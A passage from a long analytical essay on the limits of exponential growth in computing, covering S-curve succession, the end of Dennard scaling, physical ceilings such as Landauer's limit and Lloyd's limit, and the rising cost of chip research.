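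The sum of several S-curves can also grow much less steadily than its average rate suggests. Suppose again that F = 1,000 and T = 20, and that each technology doubles every year in its early phase. From the third to the eighth year after the old technology passes half its ceiling, the total grows by only about 38%. In the next ten years it grows about 160-fold. Someone looking at the data during those first five years couldn't tell whether growth was pausing or ending.

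When the old technology passes half its ceiling in this example, its successor is still more than 500 times worse. Someone still has to pay for the successor's development, and the money has often come from a side market that valued something else. Transistors went into hearing aids, where size and battery life mattered, and sales for video games funded graphics processors long before sales for AI did. Large chip companies also search for successors, because they lose their market if a competitor finds one first. This is a good reason to expect many attempts, but it doesn't guarantee that one will work by a given date.

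### The end of Dennard scaling

Chip makers met a real limit in the early 2000s, and the record since then is the best available test of succession. For about three decades they had relied on a method that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A transistor uses power each time it switches, roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Dennard's method shrinks all dimensions and the voltage by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, a transistor takes up half the area. Its capacitance and voltage each fall by 1.4 and it can switch 1.4 times as fast, so its power halves as well. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, and the chip gets no hotter.

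The voltage stopped shrinking. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but a small current still leaks through below it. This leakage depends on the thermal motion of electrons, which is set by temperature and doesn't change with the transistor's size. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage as much as tenfold. Designers could ignore the leakage while it was tiny, but after enough generations it became a large part of a chip's power use, so they had to stop lowering the threshold, and with it the supply voltage.

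| After one generation (dimensions shrink by 1.4) | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage and clock speed stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2x | 2x |
| Clock speed | 1.4x | unchanged |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 times lower | 1.4 times lower |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 1.4x |

The web page *Dennard scaling* dates the breakdown to around 2006, with early signs in a Pentium 4 model of 2004. The breakdown is clearest in the clock speeds of personal computers, which rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, a k of 0.32. At that rate they would be about 7,000 gigahertz today, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

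According to the table, with a new generation every two years, energy efficiency would grow at k = 0.52 while the voltage shrinks and at 0.17 once it is fixed. Koomey and his colleagues measured a smaller fall, from 0.44 before 2000 to 0.27 afterwards. The earlier rate was lower than predicted because manufacturers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. The later rate was higher than predicted partly because the period includes a few years of faster growth, and partly because engineers found other ways to save energy. So a limit on one technology reduced k, and the substitutes made up only part of the loss.

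### What took the place of faster clocks

No new kind of switch replaced the silicon transistor after 2005. Chip designers found different ways to use the same transistors, and some of the resulting gains can last longer than others.

Multicore chips came first. If one processor can't run faster, manufacturers can put two on the chip, then four. They can repeat this for as long as transistors keep shrinking, but the gain comes from the shrinking itself, and every extra core needs power. Extra cores also help only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, they can't make it more than ten times faster. The exponential growth of the 1990s ended for such programs, but it continued for graphics, simulations and neural networks, which consist of many similar calculations that can run at once.

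A conventional processor uses much of its area and energy to fetch instructions, predict which will come next and keep data nearby. A graphics processor has simpler cores and gives more of the chip to arithmetic, and the tensor cores in AI chips do the same for matrix calculations. The gain can be large, but designers can make this change only once, because when arithmetic already takes up most of the chip, there is little left to convert.

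The gains from lower precision have an even clearer limit. A circuit for 16-bit numbers is smaller than one for 32-bit numbers and moves less data, so a chip can do at least twice as many operations. Numbers can be halved in length only five times between 32 bits and one. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support 4-bit numbers, which is three halvings, and many models may not work well with 2-bit or 1-bit numbers.

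These one-time gains can make k look more durable than it is. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips from 2016 and 2025, performance per dollar grew with k = 0.40, on a measure that multiplies operations by bits. If the older chip is rated at 16 bits and the newer one at 4, operations per dollar grew four times as much, with k = 0.55. The extra 0.15 comes from using shorter numbers, and it will disappear when the numbers can't get any shorter.

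### Is the whole curve an S-curve?

The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accepts that small S-curves follow one another, but argues that together they form a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. In the formula above, F and T don't stay fixed, because the steps get larger until the middle of the larger S-curve and smaller after it.

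Kurzweil also expects a final ceiling, but not in this century, so the two really disagree about the date. Modis tries to estimate it by asking when an S-curve stops looking like an exponential. If t₀ is the time at which the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is higher by a factor of

$$1 + e^{a(t - t_0)}$$

The gap between an exponential and an S-curve reaches 15% when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling. Modis considers this the point where people can tell the two apart, and concludes that the ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

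For a curve that hasn't visibly bent yet, however, this gives only a minimum. The ceiling is at least seven times the curve's current level, and it could be a million times that level. To get a maximum, Modis adds that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, and he compares a younger process to a seedling that rabbits can still eat. There is no obvious reason to believe this about computers. A machine's usefulness depends on what people need it for, not on a distant physical limit.

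The same calculation supports a better argument for caution, which Modis doesn't make. Machines from the same year often differ in price-performance by a factor of two or more, so nobody would notice a 15% gap on a real chart. The S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling, with just one doubling left. Growth could therefore look exponential for a century even if the ceiling were quite close.

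Modis also forecast that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold from their 2012 level and level off by the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell processor had 104 billion in 2024. That is a 15-fold increase, although the newer piece is also larger. The comparison is loose because Modis used Intel's processors. Doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold increase. The actual doubling time was 3.1 years, so growth slowed as he expected, but it far exceeded his eightfold limit.

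Modis's other forecasts did worse. He judges a technology's age by the time between new versions, which should get shorter as the end approaches. Windows XP had gone longer without a successor than any earlier version of Windows, and the versions after it were replaced sooner, so he placed the end of Windows development in the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than XP. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population for a decade or so. Smartphones helped take it far beyond that, which is the kind of succession Kurzweil describes.

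The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. When Modis fits an S-curve to the world's population using data from 1900 to 2009, it stays below ten billion people until 2100, but when he uses data from the year 0 to 2000, it levels off at 1.75 trillion. Fitting an S-curve to computing has the same weakness, so a useful estimate of the ceiling has to come from another source, such as physics or economics.

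### Technologies without a successor

Another objection is that Kurzweil may have chosen examples that fit his law and left out technologies that break it. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a LessWrong forum post, raises this suspicion, but a commenter replied that the charge isn't much use without specifics.

Aircraft are one case where new technology stopped bringing higher speeds. Jets replaced propellers and made flight much faster, so in 1970 a chart of aircraft speed would have looked like good evidence that a new technology takes over when the old one is exhausted. By 1976, passengers could cross the Atlantic on Concorde at twice the speed of sound. But the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft still dates from that year, and no supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde since it retired in 2003.

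Plotting the best machine of each period shows how computing has grown so far. Using the chart as evidence for a law is a problem, because people chose to study computing's growth after seeing that it had grown. Kurzweil applies his law to all technology, so aircraft count as evidence against it. A narrower version is easier to defend. Engineers can't make a passenger smaller, but they can represent a number with less and less material, so computing had much more room to improve than transport.

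*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested the shape of growth on a broader sample of 25 technologies in lighting, printing, displays, data storage, data transfer and car batteries. It compared how well nine models predicted the last five years of performance from the earlier data. The paper's own model, Step and Wait, assumes that performance stays flat and then jumps. For each technology, it divides the estimated typical size of a jump by the estimated typical wait, which is the same calculation as ln F / T on a smaller scale.

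| Model, using only past performance | Median error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| No improvement at all | 0.24 |
| Step and Wait | 0.20 |

Both the exponential and the S-curve did worse than assuming that nothing would change, so neither smooth curve is a reliable guide to a single technology over a few years. Many technologies go five years between jumps, so a period without change doesn't mean that they have stopped improving. When Sood and colleagues added information such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential improved to 0.30 and Step and Wait to 0.13.

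The size of each improvement and the wait between improvements vary widely, even among technologies that do the same job. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months on average, while optical storage improved 3.6-fold after a wait of almost 11 years. The resulting growth constants are 0.28 and 0.12 per year. For incandescent lamps, the constant was between 0.01 and 0.02, or one doubling every 35 to 70 years.

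The study found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, as Kurzweil would expect. But when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, possibly because they had to share researchers and money. A long list of possible successors is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Sood and colleagues also describe how flat LCD screens replaced picture tubes. LCDs first overtook tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes then regained the lead for a few years, and Sony kept investing in them. The tubes were still improving when LCDs overtook them for good in 2001. The study didn't include processors, so it can't show what will happen to them, but it does suggest that a takeover depends more on how good the new technology is than on whether the old one is exhausted.

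### The candidates in 2026

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Nanotube processors remain in the laboratory. Chipmakers have instead kept improving silicon chips by changing the transistor's structure. In the latest design, the gate that switches the transistor surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage. Samsung began producing it in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025.

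The gains per generation are now modest. TSMC advertises more than 15% higher density than its previous generation and up to 30% less power at the same speed. At 15% per generation, with a new generation every two or three years, density doubles every 10 to 15 years. Energy efficiency would double every four to six years at best, if it depended on the transistors alone. Manufacturers are also working on stacking the two types of transistor that a circuit needs, which could nearly halve the circuit's area but would be another one-time gain.

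Stacking already works for memory. Flash chips have more than 300 layers of cells, and AI processors sit next to stacks of about a dozen memory chips. Processors are harder to stack because they produce much more heat. Two equal layers of logic send twice as much heat through the same surface as one, which is the same power-density problem that ended Dennard scaling. Stacking saves energy by shortening the distance data has to travel, but arithmetic takes as much energy in the second layer as in the first. Each layer also costs money to make, so stacking doesn't necessarily increase capacity per dollar.

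Light is good for moving data, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optical connections. Computing with light is less advanced. Beams of light pass through each other without interacting, which is useful in a cable but makes it hard for one beam to switch another. Optical components are also much larger than transistors, because they can't easily be smaller than the wavelength of the light. Experimental chips can multiply matrices optically, but they still need electronics to store the data and do the remaining steps.

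Superconducting logic comes closest to being a new kind of switch. Its basic component, the Josephson junction, switches within a few trillionths of a second and uses very little energy. But the circuits have to be kept at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes at least 70 watts of electricity and in practice several hundred. The largest superconducting circuits have around a million junctions, while one piece of Blackwell silicon has about 100,000 times as many transistors. If the number of junctions doubled every year and transistor counts kept doubling every three years, closing that gap would take 25 years. It would still take 15 years if each junction were fast enough to do the work of a hundred transistors.

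## How many doublings do physical limits allow?

Physics sets a ceiling for every computing technology, including whatever comes after silicon. If a quantity y has a ceiling M, the number of doublings left is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{M}{y}$$

The number of doublings depends on the logarithm of M, so even enormous errors in M change it little. A ceiling a thousand times higher adds only ten doublings. Those would take 20 years at one doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, or seven and a half years at one every nine months, the recent pace of AI chip sales.

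### The efficiency limit of silicon

The nearest of these ceilings concerns energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule conventional silicon chips can reach. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all processors.) They added the energy that one operation loses in transistors to the energy it loses in wires:

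$$E = Q N + C L N V^2$$

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges a wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to voltage V.

They gave every quantity a range. For N, they started from a lean circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of them switch at a time, so N is at least 30. But real chips have a lot of extra circuitry. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. They therefore set the upper limit for N at 3,000.

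The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In theory, 0.036 volts is enough to switch a transistor, but such low voltages are impractical because of leakage, which also ended Dennard scaling. The capacitance of wires hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and Ho and his co-authors allowed for at most a tenfold improvement.

Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers that are twice as long takes about four times as many steps, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as many as a 4-bit one, and the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves a factor of 207, or 7.7 doublings. Those doublings would take 15 years at one every two years, or six years at one every nine months.

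Efficiency has grown more slowly than either, doubling every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2042. An error of one standard deviation in the estimate, a factor of five in either direction, would move the date to 2036 or 2048.

The gap also depends on the number format. Nvidia rates its newer GB300 at about 15 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second for 1,400 watts, or 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about 440 times below the 4-bit limit, which leaves 8.8 doublings, more than the older chip has left. The gap is larger because Ho and colleagues assume that halving the number of bits saves a factor of four in energy, while actual chips often gain only about a factor of two.

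A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits price-performance too. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became ten times cheaper for the same performance and used as much energy as before, the electricity would cost as much as the chip. Even free chips would then only halve the cost of computing. At the recent growth rate of price-performance (k = 0.40), a tenfold gain takes less than six years.

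### Why engineers often get past stated limits

Engineers have broken limits that looked just as firm. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives the example of printing circuits with light. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, focused by the best lenses, should not be able to print details smaller than about 70 nanometres. Yet chip makers used it for the 45-nanometre generation and went on to the 14-nanometre one. (These names exaggerate the achievement, because they no longer correspond to the size of any particular part.)

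The formula correctly described how light spreads, but people who applied it to chips had assumed that the mask, the stencil through which the light shines, must look like the finished circuit. Engineers instead calculated distorted masks whose blurred image has the right shape. Designers also found a way around a limit when the insulating layer in transistors was only a few atoms thick and could hardly get thinner. They raised the transistor's channel into a fin and wrapped the gate around it, which controlled the current better without a thinner layer.

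Markov also gives examples of forecasts that were too optimistic. The semiconductor industry's roadmap once predicted that processors would run at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz. A proposed limit should therefore be judged by which of its assumptions an engineer could drop.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the silicon limit excluded circuits that recover their energy, signals carried by light or electron spin, and processors that compute inside the memory. Any of these might exceed the factor of 207. The estimate is an upper limit for one technology, and it leaves open whether a successor will be ready by the 2040s.

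### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit that applies to transistors and to any other switch. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases heat of at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy (it has nothing to do with the growth constant k). At room temperature this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, apparently because they left out the ln 2, but this hardly affects their result.

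Erasing a bit takes energy because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Suppose a circuit sets a bit to 0 whatever its value was before. The bit no longer shows whether it was 0 or 1, but that difference has to persist somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms. This raises the atoms' entropy by at least k_B ln 2 per bit, which at temperature T means at least k_BT ln 2 of heat.

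Comparing this limit with a chip requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. If a multiplication replaces two 16-bit numbers with one, it erases at least 16 bits, which takes at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. An H100 uses about 15 million times as much energy per operation, which leaves room for 24 doublings of energy efficiency. Those would take 48 years at one doubling every two years, or 18 years at one every nine months. If every switch in a lean multiplier erased a bit, each multiplication would erase about 480 bits, leaving room for only 19 doublings.

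A working computer also needs a safety margin, because heat pushes a bit across an energy barrier of k_BT ln 2 about half the time. The chance falls as e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the barrier's energy, so at 40 k_BT it is about 4 in 10¹⁸. Even then, a chip would make roughly 60 errors a second if a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switched in each cycle at 1.83 GHz. For this reason, Ho and his co-authors put the energy per switch one or two orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum.

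Cooling the computer doesn't help. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, erasing a bit releases 1/75 as much heat as at room temperature. But an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove each joule of that heat, so the total energy used is the same as at room temperature.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything could avoid it. An ordinary AND gate is irreversible because it returns 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Those two bits are unchanged, so applying the gate again undoes the step.

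The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run this way. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs the program backwards to clear the rest. This takes extra memory and about twice as many steps.

The circuits also have to work slowly. Charging a wire abruptly wastes half of CV², where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the wire's resistance. Running ten times slower therefore cuts the energy loss by a factor of ten, but the same output then needs ten times as many circuits. As long as an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity, the extra circuits would cost far more than the electricity they save.

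By 2014, researchers had built superconducting circuits that lost less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, but Markov reports that the circuits apparently failed to scale to large sizes. Even a reversible computer can't avoid erasure forever. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a system with finite memory must eventually erase something to make room for new observations. Reversible computing could therefore push the energy limit much further away, but probably not remove it.

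### How much heat the Earth can take

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. If that grew by 17% a year, k would be ln 1.17 = 0.157, and electricity use would double every 4.4 years. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.07 billion TWh a year, which is 2.2 million times as much. Data centres would match it after

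$$t = \frac{\ln(2.2 \times 10^6)}{0.157} \approx 93 \text{ years}$$

that is, in about 2118. On the simplest estimate, this would raise the Earth's average temperature from 15 to about 70°C. More efficient chips wouldn't delay the date, because the 17% is the growth in electricity use after any efficiency gains.

Heat would become a problem much earlier, because data centres' power use would reach 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs around 2089. That much extra heat is more than half of the direct heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the available sunlight would then limit the power supply. Computers in space could avoid the problem, but the whole output of the Sun is only about 32 doublings more than the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, or 140 years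 of growth at 17% a year.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI affects the economy, also limits the heat from computers, to 1% of what the Earth gives off. It assumes that chips reach the silicon limit, which gives 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Reaching that from 15 million H100-equivalents running nonstop would take about 28 doublings. About 17 of the doublings would come from using more energy, and the rest from better efficiency and shorter numbers. At one doubling every nine months, all 28 would take 21 years.

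### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, ignored all engineering and asked what one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute. For speed, he used the Margolus–Levitin theorem. To perform a logical step, a system has to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. In quantum mechanics, states change faster when they have more energy, and with average energy E this move takes at least

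$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The maximum is therefore 2E/πħ operations per second, no matter how the computer divides its energy. A million gates that share the energy each work a million times more slowly than one gate that has all of it.

One kilogram contains E = mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An H100 card weighs about a kilogram and does 10¹⁵, so there are 119 doublings left: 237 years at one every two years, or 89 at one every nine months. (Each of the chip's operations consists of thousands of logical steps. Counting those instead would take off about 12 doublings.)

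To reach this limit, the computer would have to convert all its matter into energy, so its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd calculates that removing errors from this laptop-sized machine could take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter storing about one bit per atomic nucleus, he estimates a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is a far more meaningful ceiling, though it is still 83 doublings beyond an H100.

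The Bekenstein bound limits memory in a similar way. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. For one kilogram in a sphere ten centimetres across, this is about 1.3 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated how much a litre of hot radiation with the same energy could actually store and got only 2.1 × 10³¹, so in this case the bound is very loose. It becomes exact for a black hole. One kilogram compressed into a black hole could hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five petabytes, which is less than a large data centre stores today.

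### The whole reachable universe

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, looked for a limit that holds for any civilisation, however large it grows. They assumed the universe will keep expanding at an accelerating rate, driven by a constant energy of empty space. Sufficiently distant galaxies then recede too fast for light to reach them, so even after an infinite time a civilisation can use only a finite region.

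In their scenario, the civilisation sends out self-copying machines at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes, and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for this to work, and the expansion of the universe stretches the radiation on its way back, which removes seven eighths of its energy on average. About 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules reach the civilisation.

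An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Dividing the energy by k_BT ln 2 at this temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show how they convert bits to years, but going from one bit to 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each.

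Computers have already used up some of those doublings. An H100 can do about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so if each operation processes one bit, 324 doublings remain. Starting from 15 million such chips reduces that by 24, to about 300. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, this particular limit would no longer apply. Even if Krauss and Starkman's figure were a million times too low, correcting it would add only 20 doublings.

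| Limit | Maximum | Gap to an H100 | Doublings left | Years at one per 2 years | Years at one per 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon efficiency | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule | 207 | 7.7 | 15 | 6 |
| Landauer, 16 bits erased per operation | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 24 | 48 | 18 |
| One litre of hot radiation, memory | 2.1 × 10³¹ bits | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 65 | 130 | 49 |
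| One kilogram of ordinary matter, speed | 10⁴⁰ operations per second | 10²⁵ | 83 | 166 | 62 |
| Bekenstein bound, one kilogram in a 10 cm sphere | 1.3 × 10⁴² bits | 2 × 10³⁰ | 101 | 201 | 76 |
| Margolus–Levitin, one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | 5 × 10³⁵ | 119 | 237 | 89 |
| Reachable universe, all future processing | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits | 4 × 10⁹⁷ (one chip running for a year) | 324 | about 650 | about 240 |

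The last row looks generous only because it ignores how long it takes to get anywhere. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light for t years reaches a volume proportional to t³. The proportional growth rate of t³ is

$$k = \frac{3}{t}$$

so it keeps falling. It drops below the k of two-year doubling (0.35) after less than nine years, when the expansion has only just passed the nearest stars. After a century, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260.

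The energy in Krauss and Starkman's scenario is about 2 × 10²⁰ times that of the Sun's mass, enough for 67 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a civilisation would need all of it within 135 years of using up the Sun. Light reaches some 40,000 stars in that time, enough for about 15 doublings. Expansion through space can therefore support growth for a very long time, but not at an exponential rate.

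The speed of light also limits how much a single computer can gain from more processors. In t steps, a processor can receive results only from other processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, the number of processors within that distance grows as t², and each has at most t steps to work, so together they can perform at most about t³ operations. A calculation of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors it has, and about 1,000 in a three-dimensional block. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits known.

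### What happens to k near a ceiling

All the years in the table assume that k stays constant up to the ceiling, which is unlikely. How early k starts to fall depends on the curve, and *GATE* contains two.

The heat limit in the model produces a logistic curve. If Q is the capacity that people have built and C_L the limit, the usable capacity is

$$\tilde Q = \frac{Q}{Q/C_L + 1}$$

If Q grows exponentially, this is exactly the logistic S-curve. With three doublings left, k is only 12.5% lower than at the start.

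For hardware efficiency, which the model measures in operations per year per dollar, the growth rate is instead multiplied by

$$\Lambda = \frac{\log H_{max} - \log H}{\log H_{max} - \log H_0}$$

where H is the current level, H₀ the starting level and H_max the ceiling. This is the share of the original doublings that is still left, so k starts to fall with the very first doubling. By default, the ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level, or 16.6 doublings away.

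| Doublings left | k on a logistic curve | k with the efficiency formula |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8.3 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% |

If k starts at 0.275, the model's initial rate for hardware, and nothing else changes it, the logistic curve reaches the last doubling after 42 years and the other curve after 118. At a constant k, it would take 39 years.

The default ceiling is probably somewhat too high. *GATE* takes the starting level from the H100's 16-bit performance but derives the ceiling from the 4-bit silicon limit. If both were based on 16-bit performance, the ceiling would be about ten times lower and only 13 doublings above the starting level. This lower ceiling is still within the model's range of uncertainty.

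Neither formula fits the history of energy efficiency very well. If we count back from the H100 at the rates Koomey and his colleagues measured, silicon's present limit was about 50 doublings away in the mid-1940s and 16 in 2000. Under the efficiency formula, k should have fallen by two thirds between those dates, but it stayed close to 0.44. Growing research budgets may have offset the expected fall, as they can in the model. Under the logistic formula, k should have stayed at 0.44 after 2000 as well, but it fell to 0.27 when Dennard scaling ended, while the limit was still more than a dozen doublings away.

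### Near and distant ceilings

Ho's two co-authors have also argued that fundamental limits are too distant to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century. They define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year. People use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and the two think fundamental physics would allow computers on Earth to do 10⁴⁰ operations a year. If simulating a human brain takes 10²³ operations a year, that would be enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, more than ten million for every living person.

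This ceiling applies to the total amount of computing on Earth with any technology, while the silicon limit, only eight doublings away, applies to the number of operations that one technology gets from a joule. Silicon couldn't reach 10⁴⁰ operations a year in practice, because even at its efficiency limit it would need 2 × 10²⁴ joules, over half of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs in a year. But the argument about the economy still holds under the silicon limit, because the heat limit in *GATE*, which assumes silicon, would allow 250,000 virtual workers per person.

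A constant growth rate k for computing capacity is much harder to defend. Once chips stop getting more efficient, the number of operations per second can grow only as fast as computers' electricity use. If that electricity use grew by 17% a year, capacity would double every 4.4 years instead of every nine months.

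## How much more research does each doubling need?

Chips can become too expensive to improve long before they reach a physical limit. Moore's law held for about four decades, but companies spent more and more on research to get each doubling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the increase.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 manufacturers of chip-making equipment. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree, because a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double can hire only as many people as before. The result is the number of "effective researchers" that the money could have paid for. It isn't a headcount, as an OECD review chapter points out, since laboratories also buy equipment and materials.

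The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, a growth constant of 0.067, or about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew throughout at a growth constant of 0.35. They define research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, so on their figures it fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8% a year. If Moore's law slowed before 2014, productivity fell even further.

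The 18-fold rise depends on which research is counted. Three quarters of Intel's patents in 1970 were for semiconductors, but only 8% were in 2010. If each company's research is counted only in proportion to its semiconductor share of patents, the rise is eightfold. A broader count that includes all the research of specialised chip companies gives a 26-fold rise. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, but the company was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, so almost any later budget would look large by comparison.

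### The research production function

Economists usually describe this relationship with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1995:

$$k = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of technology, here transistors per chip, I is research effort per year, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, progress gets harder as technology improves. λ measures how much extra researchers help at any moment, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. (It has nothing to do with the shape parameter λ of the record curves.)

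Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the rate at which k itself changes:

$$\frac{1}{k}\frac{dk}{dt} = \lambda g - \beta k$$

where g is the growth constant of research effort. If k is above λg/β it falls, and if it is below it rises. Steady growth in research therefore leads to a steady k in the end:

$$k = r g, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The ratio r is the returns to research. When research effort grows exponentially, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses r in the same way and gives computations per dollar as an example of performance.

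For transistors, r is 0.35/0.067, or about 5.2. Counting doublings gives about the same answer, because over the 43 years transistor counts doubled 21.5 times and research effort doubled 4.2 times. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 and get β = 0.2, which makes r about 5. They also tried λ = 0.75, which slows the fall in productivity to 5.1% a year, but β drops in nearly the same proportion as λ, so r hardly changes.

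An r of 5 is very high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, so r is only 0.3. Doubling research multiplied transistor counts by about 36, but raised the economy's productivity by only about 23%. Even so, research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, halving every 10 years instead of every 13, because chip research grew so much faster that the industry used up its easier improvements sooner.

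### What happens if research stops growing

A constant research budget doesn't give a constant k. If research effort grew at g₀ and then stays level for t years, the equation gives

$$k(t) = \frac{k_0}{1 + \lambda g_0 t}$$

so k falls towards zero, although A never stops rising. How fast this happens depends on λ, even when r is the same. *GATE* uses a central estimate of 0.4.

| Years since research stopped growing | Doubling time with λ = 1 | Doubling time with λ = 0.4 |
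|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 40 | 7.4 years | 4.1 years |

After 40 years, transistor counts would have grown about 840-fold with λ = 1 and 12,000-fold with λ = 0.4, compared with a millionfold at a constant k. A forecaster might not notice the slowdown for a decade, especially with λ = 0.4.

The industry could probably afford to keep increasing research by 7% a year for several decades. *GATE* puts spending on hardware research at $100 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output. Since Bloom and colleagues measure effort in wages, that share would rise whenever the number of effective researchers grows faster than the workforce. If research grows by 7% a year and the workforce by 1%, the share doubles about every 12 years, reaching 1% of world output in about 40 years and 10% in about 80. Once the share stops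 rising, research grows only as fast as the workforce, and k settles at about 0.05, a doubling every 13 years, unless machines take over some of the work.

### Did research really get less productive?

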